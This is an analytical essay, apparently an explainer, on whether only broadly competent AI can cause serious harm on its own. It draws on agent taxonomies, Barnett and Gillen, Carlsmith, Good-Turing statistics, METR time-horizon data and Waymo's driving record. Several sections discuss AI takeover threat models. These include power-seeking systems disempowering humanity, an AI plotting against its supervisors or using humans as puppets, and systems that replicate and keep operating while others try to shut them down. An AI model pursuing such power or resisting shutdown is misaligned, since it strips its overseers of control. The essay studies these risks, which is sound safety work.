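# Do unforeseen obstacles mean that only generally competent AI can be dangerous on its own?

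## What does the argument claim?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by taking actions without a person directing each step. A driverless taxi is one example. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, an overview by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a research tool that draws up a plan for searching the internet and then carries it out. Agents vary widely in how many kinds of task they can do. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go, could only play Go. Agents built on large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text, can use the same model to write code, fill in web forms and plan a holiday.

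According to one argument in AI safety, only a broadly competent AI system can be dangerous on its own. The reasoning is that a system acting on its own keeps meeting obstacles that nobody foresaw, and only a broadly competent one can get past them. A narrow system, which is competent in a single domain and has little ability to work out what lies outside it, will therefore get stuck before it does serious damage. If this is right, governments and developers who worry about AI acting on its own can concentrate on the most general systems, but if they do so and the argument is wrong, they will overlook dangerous systems that are less general.

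### Agents and autonomy

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe agents along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control. They grade it on a six-step scale adapted from the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for self-driving cars. On the lowest step, the system can act only as its principal (the person or group it works for) dictates. Further up, it does most tasks alone but relies on the principal for critical decisions. On the second-highest step, it does everything alone "in certain circumstances", and on the highest it needs no oversight in any setting.

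Circumstances matter because a driverless taxi on mapped streets in mild weather can be highly autonomous with only a narrow range of abilities, as long as it stays inside its operating domain, the places and conditions for which its makers designed it. The dispute is over whether a narrow system can also be highly autonomous in a much wider range of places and conditions.

Efficacy is the agent's power to change its surroundings, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat it as a loose proxy for risk. Their grade depends on how much control the agent has and whether it works in a simulation, through human intermediaries or directly on physical objects. An agent with limited control over a physical setting gets the same grade as one with moderate control that has to work through people. The top grade goes to systems with comprehensive control over a physical environment, and their examples include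 a controller of critical infrastructure. The grade doesn't depend on how many kinds of task a system can do, so software that could only run a power grid might earn the top one.

*Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026), which adopts the four dimensions, describes generality as a range from highly specialised agents to general-purpose agents that shift between domains. Autonomy and generality are separate scales, so an agent could in principle score high on one and low on the other. The argument amounts to a claim that no dangerous agent scores this way.

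That is a claim about the world, but some common definitions of agency and autonomy would make it true regardless of the facts. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define an AI agent as a system that acts "across multiple domains", which taken literally would exclude AlphaGo, although they profile AlphaGo as an agent. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes the standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, as saying that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on its own percepts and learning. By that standard, a weapon that followed a fixed program to choose and kill its victims with no human involved would not be very autonomous. Definitions like these can rule out dangerously autonomous narrow systems, but the systems could still cause serious harm. "Dangerous autonomy" therefore means here the ability to cause serious harm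 through a course of action with little or no human direction, wherever the system's know-how came from.

### Two senses of generality

The word "general" can mislead in a similar way. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, finds that AI research has historically treated intelligence both as a collection of skills and as the ability to acquire skills. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, reflected the first idea in 1968 when he defined AI as the science of making machines perform tasks that would require intelligence if humans did them. The second idea appears in a definition that goes back to John McCarthy, another founder, in which machines do tasks they have never seen and nobody has prepared them for.

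In people, the ability to perform tasks and the ability to learn them go together. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong chess player must have learned the game with abilities that would be useful for much else. The same inference fails for machines because, as Chollet points out, developers can "buy" skill for a system with built-in knowledge or enough training data. The system's skill then reflects how much the developers knew or how much data they collected. A program may have a thousand skills acquired this way and still be unable to do a task outside them. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) similarly objects that the usual contrast between "narrow AI" and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) conflates the ability to learn tasks with the ability to perform them.

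The argument about obstacles depends mainly on the ability to work things out. It assumes that nobody taught the system how to deal with the obstacle, so the system's existing skills help only if one of them happens to fit. Breadth of skill also matters. For example, working out that a supplier is lying about a delivery date takes some familiarity with suppliers. "General competence" therefore means both skill across many domains and the ability to work out unfamiliar problems.

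Chollet also distinguishes three degrees of generalisation. Local generalisation covers new cases of a familiar kind, such as a new photograph of a cat when the system has been trained on many others. Broad generalisation covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations that the system's creators could not have foreseen. His examples are a car that can drive anywhere and a robot that can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee. Extreme generalisation covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has met before. He adds that a situation may be new to the system even though its developers expected it and wrote a rule for it. A situation that is new to both the system and its developers is a harder test, and the argument's unforeseen obstacles are of this kind.

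The coffee-making robot is a problem for the argument because it would cope with unforeseen obstacles but be useless outside the kitchen. The argument considers only narrow systems that get stuck and general systems that do not. If systems like the robot are possible in domains where harm is possible, the argument leaves out systems that are flexible but not general. A defender of the argument has to show that real obstacles are not confined to a single domain.

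### The four premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Action in the world meets obstacles that nobody can list in advance.
2. Narrow systems fail at the obstacles that lie outside their training.
3. Serious harm requires getting past such obstacles.
4. Nothing else can replace general competence: a system cannot make up for the lack of it by avoiding obstacles, by trying again and again, or by getting help from outside.

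Therefore a system must be generally competent to be dangerously autonomous.

Premise 1 is about environments. The evidence for it comes from the statistics of rare events and from the records of systems that have operated for years in open surroundings, especially driverless cars. The premise cannot hold equally in every environment. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* lists clear documentation, consistent structure and repetition as features that make public-sector tasks easy to automate. A job with all three presents few unforeseen obstacles. Some harmful jobs seem to have these features too, such as sending the same fraudulent message to a million addresses.

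Premise 2 also needs careful definitions. If "narrow" means having little ability to work out what lies outside a domain, then narrow systems do badly there by definition. Tests can show how sharply their performance falls when something unfamiliar turns up inside the domain, and whether general systems do any better. If general systems also failed at novel obstacles, the conclusion would still follow, because general competence could be necessary without being sufficient, but it would give no reason to fear general systems more than narrow ones.

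We can check premise 3 against past accidents, break-ins, frauds and sabotage, with or without AI, by asking whether the perpetrator or the machine had to improvise. The result depends heavily on what counts as "serious" harm. A defender can always answer a counterexample by saying that its harm was too small to count, but after enough such answers the premise covers only catastrophes. That version may be defensible, but it is a much narrower claim than people usually take the argument to make.

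Premise 4 is the easiest of the four to refute, because it says that no substitute works, and a single working one would disprove it. The relevant evidence is which victims attackers pick, how many failures they can tolerate, and what they buy or borrow. Premise 4 also interacts with premise 2. A system that succeeds once in a thousand attempts fails in the ordinary sense, which supports the claim that narrow systems fail. But if it can make a hundred thousand attempts, and nobody reacts to the early ones, it should succeed about a hundred times.

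### Barnett and Gillen on hard tasks

The closest published statement of the reasoning appears in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* (Barnett and Gillen, 2024), by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI. Barnett and Gillen ask what an AI would have to be like to carry out science on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer. They call such work a "hard task", which they define as one with a very large space of possible action sequences, few of which succeed. A hard task is also outcome-oriented, meaning that one can describe the desired result but not the steps to it. It is novel, because the AI must do things it was not initially trained to do, and diverse, because it requires a wide range of skills.

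They illustrate novelty and diversity with concrete examples. Someone designing a fusion rocket has to deal with the steel producer, test the steel, and renegotiate or change supplier if the tests go badly. An advanced coding assistant will sometimes have to track down an odd hardware fault that has little to do with code. Resources run short at different times, so a method that worked last month no longer fits. Opponents look for the strategies the agent has least experience with. Unlike the coffee-making robot, these examples give a reason to think that obstacles spill over from one domain into another, since a rocket engineer's trouble with steel may turn into a commercial dispute.

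Barnett and Gillen then consider two ways an AI could handle obstacles. It could compute a response to each one in advance, but that would take an enormous amount of computation and wouldn't cover classes of obstacle that nobody thought of. Or it could store the desired outcome and work out a response when an obstacle appears. They conclude that an AI that copes with many diverse obstacles probably works the second way. They also argue by induction that an AI that has overcome a hundred particular obstacles on the way to a goal can likely overcome another of roughly the same class.

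They call the resulting behaviour approximately consequentialist, meaning that one can describe it well as choosing actions for the sake of an outcome, and they offer a simple formal condition for a goal of this kind:

MI(a ; g | s) ≤ ε

Here a stands for the AI's early actions, s for a short run of later states of the world, and g for whether the AI achieved its goal. MI is mutual information, a measure of how much an observer can learn about one thing from knowing another, and ε is a small number. Once an observer knows the later states, learning the AI's early actions adds almost nothing about whether it succeeded. This doesn't hold when the goal is to follow a recipe step by step, because taking the steps is then part of succeeding.

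Barnett and Gillen argue that an AI able to do hard tasks will be goal-directed. Because current training methods specify goals imprecisely, they conclude that such an AI will probably pursue goals its makers did not intend, with catastrophic results. They start from an AI that can already do hard tasks and infer what else must be true of it. The argument about narrow systems runs the other way. It starts from a dangerous AI and infers that the AI must have been able to overcome novel and diverse obstacles. This does not follow from Barnett and Gillen's reasoning, because showing that AIs able to do hard tasks are dangerous does not show that all other AIs are safe.

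Some of Barnett and Gillen's remarks suggest that only generally competent AI can be dangerous on its own. In a footnote they write that AIs can easily be both safe and capable of simpler work, such as writing relatively simple code. Elsewhere they give GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when they wrote, as an example of a system that is safe because it is not capable of powerful planning. But "can easily be safe" is a weaker claim than "must be safe", and the remark about GPT-4 comes in a discussion of whether an AI might plot against the people supervising it, not of what the same model might do in a loop of automated attacks. GPT-4 is also a poor example of a narrow system, because it was general in the sense of having a great many skills, even though by their own description it often broke down when it met novel obstacles.

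Other passages in Barnett and Gillen's work, which comes closest to the argument, support the opposite side. They observe that a researcher who lacks a skill can either acquire it or find a route that doesn't need it, and they list other people's labour among the resources a project may draw on. They also imagine an AI that tells its human supervisors what to train it on next, which they describe as the AI using the human as a puppet. But they don't think avoiding obstacles and borrowing help are enough for a large scientific project, because removing one bottleneck only exposes the next. Dramatic progress therefore requires a system that can attack nearly every type of bottleneck. It remains to be shown that doing harm is like curing cancer in this respect, since an AI might be able to switch to an easier kind of harm, while someone who wants to cure cancer can't settle for curing an easier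 disease.

### Carlsmith's lower threshold

Carlsmith is concerned with AI systems permanently disempowering almost all of humanity, which is worse than most versions of "serious harm", yet he requires less breadth of capability. The systems he worries about have three properties. The first is advanced capability, meaning that the system outperforms any human at "some set of tasks" that bring considerable power to whoever performs them very well. His examples are scientific research, engineering, business, military and political strategy, hacking, and persuasion. He says explicitly that this need not amount to human-level AI, superintelligence or AGI. The system may also consist of many smaller systems working together.

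He returns to the point when he considers specialisation as a safety measure, and he argues both sides. He thinks an AI skilled at one kind of scientific research, but not at hacking, persuasion, investing or military strategy, would be much less dangerous than a general one and about as useful for curing cancer. He adds that specialised systems may respond less flexibly when their surroundings change, which is a cautious form of premise 2. But he says the specialised systems he has in mind "can be very dangerous". One that excels at breaking into computers and copying itself can spread widely, one skilled in science can design a new virus, and one that controls automated weapons can use them.

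Carlsmith's example of a specialised hacker does not clearly count against the argument, because he also requires two other properties. One is agentic planning, which means making and carrying out plans based on a model of the world. The other is strategic awareness, which means that the model is broad and accurate enough to represent what gaining power over people would bring. AlphaGo could plan but modelled only the Go board, and Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars also fall short. The hacker therefore has one outstanding skill and a wide understanding of the world, so it is not narrow in the sense of having little ability to work out what lies outside its domain. Carlsmith also warns that his capability condition is closer to a necessary condition than a sufficient one, and that it includes some systems that might not be very threatening on their own.

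The remaining difference is that Carlsmith thinks a dangerous system can lack most skills, while the argument rules this out because such a system would sooner or later need a skill it doesn't have. Carlsmith also allows for many smaller systems working together, which raises a problem for premise 4 about what counts as one system. If ten narrow programs cover for one another's gaps, one person may describe each as a narrow system receiving outside help, and another may describe all ten as a single general system.

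### Four test cases

"Serious harm" covers very different courses of events, and the premises do not fare equally well in all of them. Four cases will serve as tests:

- A system out of its depth causes an accident.
- A system attacks a great many people or machines and harms whichever turn out to be vulnerable.
- A system carries out an operation against one particular target that is well defended.
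- A system keeps an operation going, and pays for it, while others try to shut it down.

In the accident, the harm comes from failing to get past the obstacle. A self-driving car may kill someone because it is narrow, misreads an unfamiliar scene and drives on. Premise 3 is false in this case. A defender can reasonably answer that an accident is not a course of action. Carlsmith draws a similar distinction when he calls the damage from a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown passive, unlike the damage from an agent working to gain power. But this answer means that the argument no longer covers deaths from such accidents.

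For the mass attack, the argument depends mainly on premise 4, since an attacker content with any victim can skip the difficult ones. An attacker with a single defended target mostly can't do this, and has to get past the defender's obstacles or find someone who can. In the last case the obstacles keep changing, because the people trying to end the operation learn from each attempt. Safety researchers use the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for the ability to gain resources, make copies and adapt to new challenges without human help. The argument seems strongest here. But one of Carlsmith's footnotes mentions pathogens and computer viruses, which spread and are hard to clear away even though they lack the kind of agency and intelligence he is worried about.

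## How likely is a system to meet something it has never seen?

The argument's first premise is that nobody can list in advance every obstacle a system might meet in the world. This is almost certainly true of a public road or a company's computer network. But an unlisted obstacle stops a system only if the system runs into it. Call an obstacle novel if it blocks a task and resembles nothing in the system's training or programming. For the argument to hold, novel obstacles must also turn up often enough to stop the system before it does serious harm.

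### The long tail

Some environments contain a few common types of event and a huge number of rare ones. They have a long tail, or "heavy tail", if the rare types together make up a substantial share of events. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving cars for about thirty years, compares the tail to the big prizes in a lottery. Someone who studied a million Powerball tickets would probably see no jackpot. Severe crashes are also rare per mile, so a self-driving car's training data can easily miss the situations that lead to them.

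Koopman earlier gave a numerical example in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), a talk at a NASA workshop. He imagined two self-driving fleets that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. The first faces 100 types of surprise, and each type turns up once per 100 million miles. After a billion miles of testing, its engineers have seen every type about ten times and, with luck, have fixed them all. The second faces 100,000 types, and each turns up once per 100 billion miles. A billion miles of testing then produces about a thousand surprises, nearly all of different types, so the engineers see only about 1% of the types. Fixing all of those lengthens the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. The engineers would have to drive about 69 billion miles to halve the rate of surprises this way.

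Even that is optimistic, because it assumes that every repair works. In *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) point out that engineers may misdiagnose a fault and that a repair can introduce a new one.

The example shows that novelty can persist through an enormous amount of testing, but not that it is frequent. Even the second fleet would complete a thousand-mile journey without an unsafe surprise 999 times in 1,000. That risk may be far too high for a taxi company that makes millions of journeys, but it would hardly hinder a system that needed to make only one. The numbers are also invented. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on a 2018 slide, though in the later essay he writes that one should expect such a distribution on open roads. He adds that the safety question was always whether people could live with the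 risk from the rare cases engineers missed, not whether engineers could catch them all.

### Estimating the chance of something new

There is a simple way to estimate that remainder from experience. It goes back to Alan Turing and his fellow codebreaker I. J. Good, who published it in 1953. If someone has made n observations, and N₁ types have appeared exactly once among them, then

chance that the next observation is of a new type ≈ N₁ / n

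*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) mentions an intuitive way to read the formula. If we take one observation out of the record and its type doesn't appear in the rest, that observation would have surprised someone who had seen only the others. This happens exactly when the type appears once in the whole record, so the share of such observations is N₁/n.

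Suppose an office-work agent has logged 10,000 interruptions (events that break into its routine), and 400 types occurred just once. Dividing 400 by 10,000 gives an estimate that about 4% of future interruptions will be of a type that isn't in the log. This calculation doesn't require knowing how many types exist or what the missing ones are like.

The estimate is also fairly accurate with this much data. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, show that its average squared error over n observations is at most about 0.62/n, whatever the frequencies of the types. With 10,000 observations, the typical error is therefore at most 0.8 percentage points. That is accurate enough to distinguish 4% from 1%, but not one in 100,000 from one in a million, which may matter more if a single failure would be a disaster. Mossel and Ohannessian prove that no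 method can estimate the unseen share to within a small percentage of its true value for every possible set of frequencies. The Good-Turing estimate can do this when the distribution has a long enough tail, but not when frequencies fall very fast.

The same contrast shows why an environment can be endlessly varied and still rarely produce anything new. Two environments could each have infinitely many types of event, so that nobody could list them all. In the first, the most common type makes up half of all events, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on. After 10,000 observations, the chance that the next event is of a new type averages about one in 7,000. In the second environment, the second type is a quarter as common as the first, the third a ninth as common, the fourth a sixteenth, and so on. The chance after 10,000 observations is then about one in 145, nearly 50 times higher.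 A hundred times as many observations would cut the chance by a factor of 100 in the first environment, but only by a factor of ten in the second.

### When the estimate goes wrong

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that observations are independent and that past and future ones come from the same source, with the same frequencies. Koopman, Kane and Black give reasons to doubt these assumptions for cars. Unusual-looking pedestrians appear together on Halloween, a blizzard affects every vehicle in a city, and attackers may exploit the same security flaw in many cars at once. Moving to another place or season also changes which rare cases a car meets. Engineers call such a difference between training and use a distribution shift, and a log from before the shift may badly understate how often a car will meet something new after it. The estimate is least trustworthy when an opponent studies the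 log and deliberately does something that isn't in it.

The estimate also depends on how people sort events into types. It will be 100% if they describe every interruption in such detail that no two are alike, because N₁ will then equal n, and zero if they put every interruption into a single type, "something went wrong". For the argument about obstacles, the useful way to sort interruptions is by what the system has to do about them.

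Koopman, Kane and Black define an edge case as a rare situation that needs specific design attention. In their example, an icy road with a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway may be a rare combination, but it isn't an edge case if the car handles it without special design work. A familiar response can therefore work in an unfamiliar situation. An office agent that gets an error message it has never seen may succeed by waiting a minute and trying again. Slowing down or stopping may keep a car safe in thousands of strange situations, provided that the car can detect that it is in one. Koopman lists this as a separate requirement in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018). But stopping doesn't complete the journey, so a response that makes a car safe may be no use to a system that has to complete a task.

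Familiar things can also combine into a novel obstacle. Koopman's later essay describes a car that has learned to recognise pedestrians, poles and stop signs. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a fixed sign, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car should stay where it is until the worker turns the sign round. If the car had never met the second situation, a log of only the objects in view would not show that it was new.

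In the same essay, Koopman defines edge cases more broadly, as anything missing or under-represented in the training data. He adds that if a self-driving car makes a mistake without an equipment defect, it has by definition met an edge case. This may be a healthy attitude for an engineering team, since it keeps them from dismissing failures as bad luck. But it attributes every such failure to novelty in advance, so counting these edge cases can't test whether novel obstacles are what stops narrow systems.

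### From one interruption to a whole task

Suppose that the 4% estimate is right and that the office agent has a task with 50 interruptions. It deals with every familiar interruption, but any new one stops it for good. It finishes only if all 50 are familiar, which has a probability of 0.96⁵⁰, or about 13%. If it can solve half of the new interruptions, each interruption has a 2% chance of stopping it, and it finishes with probability 0.98⁵⁰, about 36%. If it can solve nine in ten, the figure is 0.996⁵⁰, about 82%. In general,

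chance of finishing = (1 − u(1 − s))ᵐ

where u is the share of interruptions that are new, s is the share of new ones that the system solves, and m is the number it meets. With u at 4%, the results are as follows.

| Interruptions in the task | Solves no new ones | Solves half | Solves nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66% | 82% | 96% |
| 50 | 13% | 36% | 82% |
| 200 | 0.03% | 2% | 45% |

The bottom row is good evidence for the argument. In a long task with regular surprises, a system that can't solve new problems almost always fails, while one that solves most of them succeeds nearly half the time. Even a low rate of surprises can produce this gap, because the chances of getting past each one multiply.

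But a more predictable environment can help as much as a more capable system. If only one interruption in 1,000 is new, a system that can't solve any new ones still gets through 50 interruptions 95% of the time. That is a higher success rate than that of a system that solves nine in ten new interruptions when 4% are new. As long as the chance of failure at each interruption is small, the result depends almost entirely on m × u × (1 − s), the expected number of unsolved new interruptions in the task. Halving the number of interruptions, the share that are new, or the share of new ones left unsolved therefore has about the same effect. Premise 1 alone doesn't settle any of these three quantities, so a defender of the argument has to show that harmful tasks are long, that many of their interruptions are new, or both.

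The formula understates the system's chances in some ways. It allows only one path to the goal, with no detours or second attempts. Premise 4 covers whether a system can avoid obstacles or try again. The formula also assumes that new interruptions are spread evenly. If they come in bunches, as on Halloween, a few tasks will contain many of them and more tasks will contain none, so a system that can't handle any of them will still finish more than 13% of the time.

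The formula overestimates success in one respect, because it assumes that the system never fails at anything familiar. If the agent solved every new interruption but failed at one familiar interruption in a hundred, it would finish the 50-interruption task only about 62% of the time. A low success rate on long tasks is therefore not by itself a sign that novelty is the problem.

### Do AI agents have a half-life?

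Data on AI agents are ambiguous in the same way. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, gave agents 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, general reasoning and machine learning, and compared their success rates with the time people needed for the same tasks. An agent's time horizon is the time people need for tasks that the agent completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. In early 2025 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% but 15 minutes at 80%.

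Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, however far it has got. In the terms of survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, it has a constant hazard rate. Its chance of completing a task that takes a human t minutes is then

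S(t) = 0.5^(t/T₅₀)

where T₅₀ is its 50% time horizon. The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An 80% success rate is possible only on tasks about a third as long as the 50% horizon, and a 99% success rate only on tasks about one seventieth as long. An agent with a half-life of an hour would therefore be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person less than a minute.

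Ord drew curves of this form over METR's results for six agents. He judged that they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, better for some agents and worse for others, although his have one adjustable number and METR's have two. He didn't run a formal statistical test, and he described the results as "merely suggestive".

Ord explains the pattern by suggesting that a task consists of many subtasks and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. The same reasoning applies in the office example, where an agent with a 2% chance of failing at each interruption has a half-life of about 34 interruptions. But we can't tell from the curve whether novel obstacles caused the failures, because careless slips in familiar work would produce the same shape if they happened at a steady rate. Ord also notes that METR's tasks could all be scored automatically, involved no other agents and had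 loose resource limits, so they left out some common sources of surprise.

People did better on long tasks than the half-life model predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but they succeeded on more than 20% of tasks that long. Ord suggested that people may be better at recovering from earlier mistakes. He also warned that the people in the data differed in ability, and that mixing them could produce the same pattern even if each person had a constant hazard.

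In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis. He had been persuaded by Gus Hamilton's analysis of METR's data, which used a Weibull curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ)

λ sets the overall length of task an agent can manage, and k describes how the hazard changes during the task. The hazard is constant if k is 1, as in the half-life model, and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans.

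The difference is large for long tasks. On a task ten times as long as its 50% horizon, an agent with a constant hazard would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts. With k at 0.6 it would succeed about 6% of the time, and with the human value of k about 20%. On tasks much shorter than the horizon, a lower k makes success less likely. But Ord doesn't think the data are enough to determine the shape of the curve. The type of curve METR uses fits slightly better than the Weibull, and the two give 99% time horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

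A falling hazard would suggest that an agent that has passed the early obstacles is more likely to pass the later ones. That would fit Barnett and Gillen's induction from past obstacles to similar new ones. But the curve might fall only because the tasks vary in difficulty, a possibility Ord mentioned in a 2025 footnote. Suppose half of the tasks in a test have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half 1,000 minutes. The agent will complete about 47% of the 100-minute tasks and 44% of the 200-minute tasks. Its hazard seems to have almost vanished, although it is constant within every task. The agent fails nearly all the harder tasks at both lengths, so its successes come almost entirely from the easier ones.

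*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that this problem is general. A curve of success against task length can't establish that the hazard falls within a task, however good the data, because a mixture of easier and harder tasks can produce the same curve. Repeated attempts at the same task provide more information. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a comparable two-hour task. If the hazard falls, the single long attempt is more likely to succeed, because the hazard is lower in its second hour than in the first hour of a new attempt.

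Zhao made this comparison with two sets of METR data and found no evidence of a falling hazard. For the five strongest agents in the older set, the results were evidence against a constant or falling hazard. The newer set also contained such evidence, but it disappeared when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people directly. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its conclusions rest on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, such as that the mix of easier and harder tasks stays the same as tasks get longer. Zhao thinks settling the matter would take experiments with the same task at several lengths.

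If Zhao's explanation is right, agents complete some very long tasks because those tasks are easy for their length, not because the agents become more reliable as they go. The average success rate on long tasks would then understate how often an agent could succeed if it, or its user, could choose the easy ones.

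## What has driverless driving shown about rare situations?

Driving became the standard example of a task in which rare situations matter most, because engineers could make a car drive itself well on an ordinary day decades before any company could sell driverless rides. The example also suits the argument about obstacles, since a driverless car is a specialised system that acts in open surroundings, and public authorities investigate many of its failures.

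### From demonstration to taxi service

Andrej Karpathy, who led the development of Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, described the delay between demonstrations of driverless cars and actual products in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Carnegie Mellon University had a truck that drove itself in 1986. In about 2014, a friend took Karpathy around Palo Alto, California, in an early car from what is now Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The drive was perfect, and he thought a product was close. But Waymo didn't open its driverless service to the public until October 2020, in Phoenix (CBS News, 2025, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*).

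Karpathy explains that some tasks have a large gap between demonstration and product, especially those in which failure does too much harm. He measures progress in "nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and each further nine takes about as much work as the one before. He thinks Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there. He puts serious software engineering in the same class as driving, because one mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people, whereas a bug in casual programming does little harm.

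This is a rule of thumb from someone who did the work, and nobody has shown that every nine takes equal effort. But it helps distinguish how often a system meets something it can't handle from how often its users can tolerate that. The argument about obstacles tends to confuse the two. A taxi company that could accept one failed journey in ten might have started business with something like the 2014 car.

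Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of machine learning, puts more weight on the obstacles themselves. In *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes* (August 2023), he argued that more complicated domains tend to contain more unanticipated outliers, that nobody can list them all, and that nobody had worked out how to build a car that copes with this. He quoted a 2016 interview in which he had said that driverless cars were terrific in clear weather in Palo Alto but struggled with snow, rain or anything they hadn't seen before. A person who knows little about parades can still see a crowd and decide to stop and wait, but a car that has only memorised examples may not recognise the crowd as people.

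By 2023 Marcus accepted that snow and rain were less of a problem. But within a week of California's decision to let two companies run taxis across San Francisco at all hours, one car got stuck in wet concrete and ten others stalled in a busy street after losing contact with their control centre. He concluded that scaling up without solving edge cases was an accident waiting to happen.

Marcus's essay comes close to stating the argument's first two premises. But his parade example also suggests a way around them, since a car can stop and wait for a parade without understanding it.

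### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, nearly nine-tenths of them in and around Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Waymo calculates that average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had 55 more crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, which makes its rate of such crashes 95% lower. Its rate is 82% lower for crashes causing any injury and 93% lower for crashes that injure pedestrians.

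The first of these figures implies about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance can't explain a gap this wide, even with so few crashes. If Waymo had been lucky and should have expected nearly nine, its rate would still be about 85% below the human one.

Waymo counts its crashes from the reports operators must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. For human drivers, it uses police crash records and mileage estimates from the same counties, giving more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. NHTSA estimates that about a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo corrects for this when it compares injuries of any kind but not when it compares serious injuries, so the serious-injury comparison may slightly understate its advantage. The company is judging its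 own product, but it publishes the data for others to check, and peer-reviewed journals have published earlier versions of the analysis.

The comparison has several limits. The human figures leave out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Waymo says there isn't enough mileage data to calculate a comparable crash rate for sober, attentive ones. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

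A more important limit for the argument about obstacles is that a low crash rate doesn't directly show how well a driver handles the unexpected. Waymo counts a crash only if something touches its car, so the total leaves out a taxi that blocks a fire engine or drives past children getting on a bus without hitting anything. Most miles are also ordinary, so a driver who never gets drunk, tired or distracted could have far fewer crashes than average and still handle a strange scene worse than most people would.

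### How a specialised car copes

Waymo's first defence is to limit where and when its cars drive. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, gives the industry's definition of such a system in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A "Level 4" vehicle does all the driving without human intervention, but only in specific areas or conditions, and it should be able to come to a safe stop by itself if something fails. As in the office-agent example, making new situations rarer can help as much as making the system better at solving them. But limiting where a car drives can't prevent every unusual situation, since a power cut or a flood can change conditions on a street it has driven many times.

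Inside the domain, detailed maps show the car what should be there. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, which Waymo published in August 2026, explains that maps let the onboard computer focus on what has changed, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. The car compares the maps with what it detects through three kinds of sensor. Cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, lidar measures shapes and distances with laser light, and radar tracks movement through heavy rain, fog or dust. When one sensor can't make out a scene, the others may still be able to.

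Engineers also rehearse rare events in simulation. In Waymo's simulations, other road users respond to what the car does, whereas in a replayed recording they would carry on regardless. If the simulated car brakes for someone cutting across three lanes, for example, the traffic behind it reacts. Waymo runs tens of billions of simulated miles this way. Another Waymo program, called the Critic, searches real and simulated driving for poor decisions. A separate safety layer on the car checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic law, and can block a path that risks a collision.

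None of these measures requires the car to understand a new situation. Simulation makes some unfamiliar situations familiar before the car encounters them, and the safety layer can reject a dangerous path without identifying the object in the way. The measures are weakest when no simulation covered the situation and the correct behaviour depends on what is going on, as with the road worker holding a stop sign in Koopman's example.

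For those cases the car can stop and ask a person. The NTSB defines remote assistance as information or advice that a human elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle. At a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, testified that the company's remote staff "provide guidance" and don't drive the cars. He said that the car always remains in charge of the driving and that the advice is "just one additional input" (Tangermann, 2026, *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*). He also said that some of the staff work abroad, including in the Philippines. Senator Ed Markey objected that remote staff might be using out-of-date information and that the arrangement could create security weaknesses.

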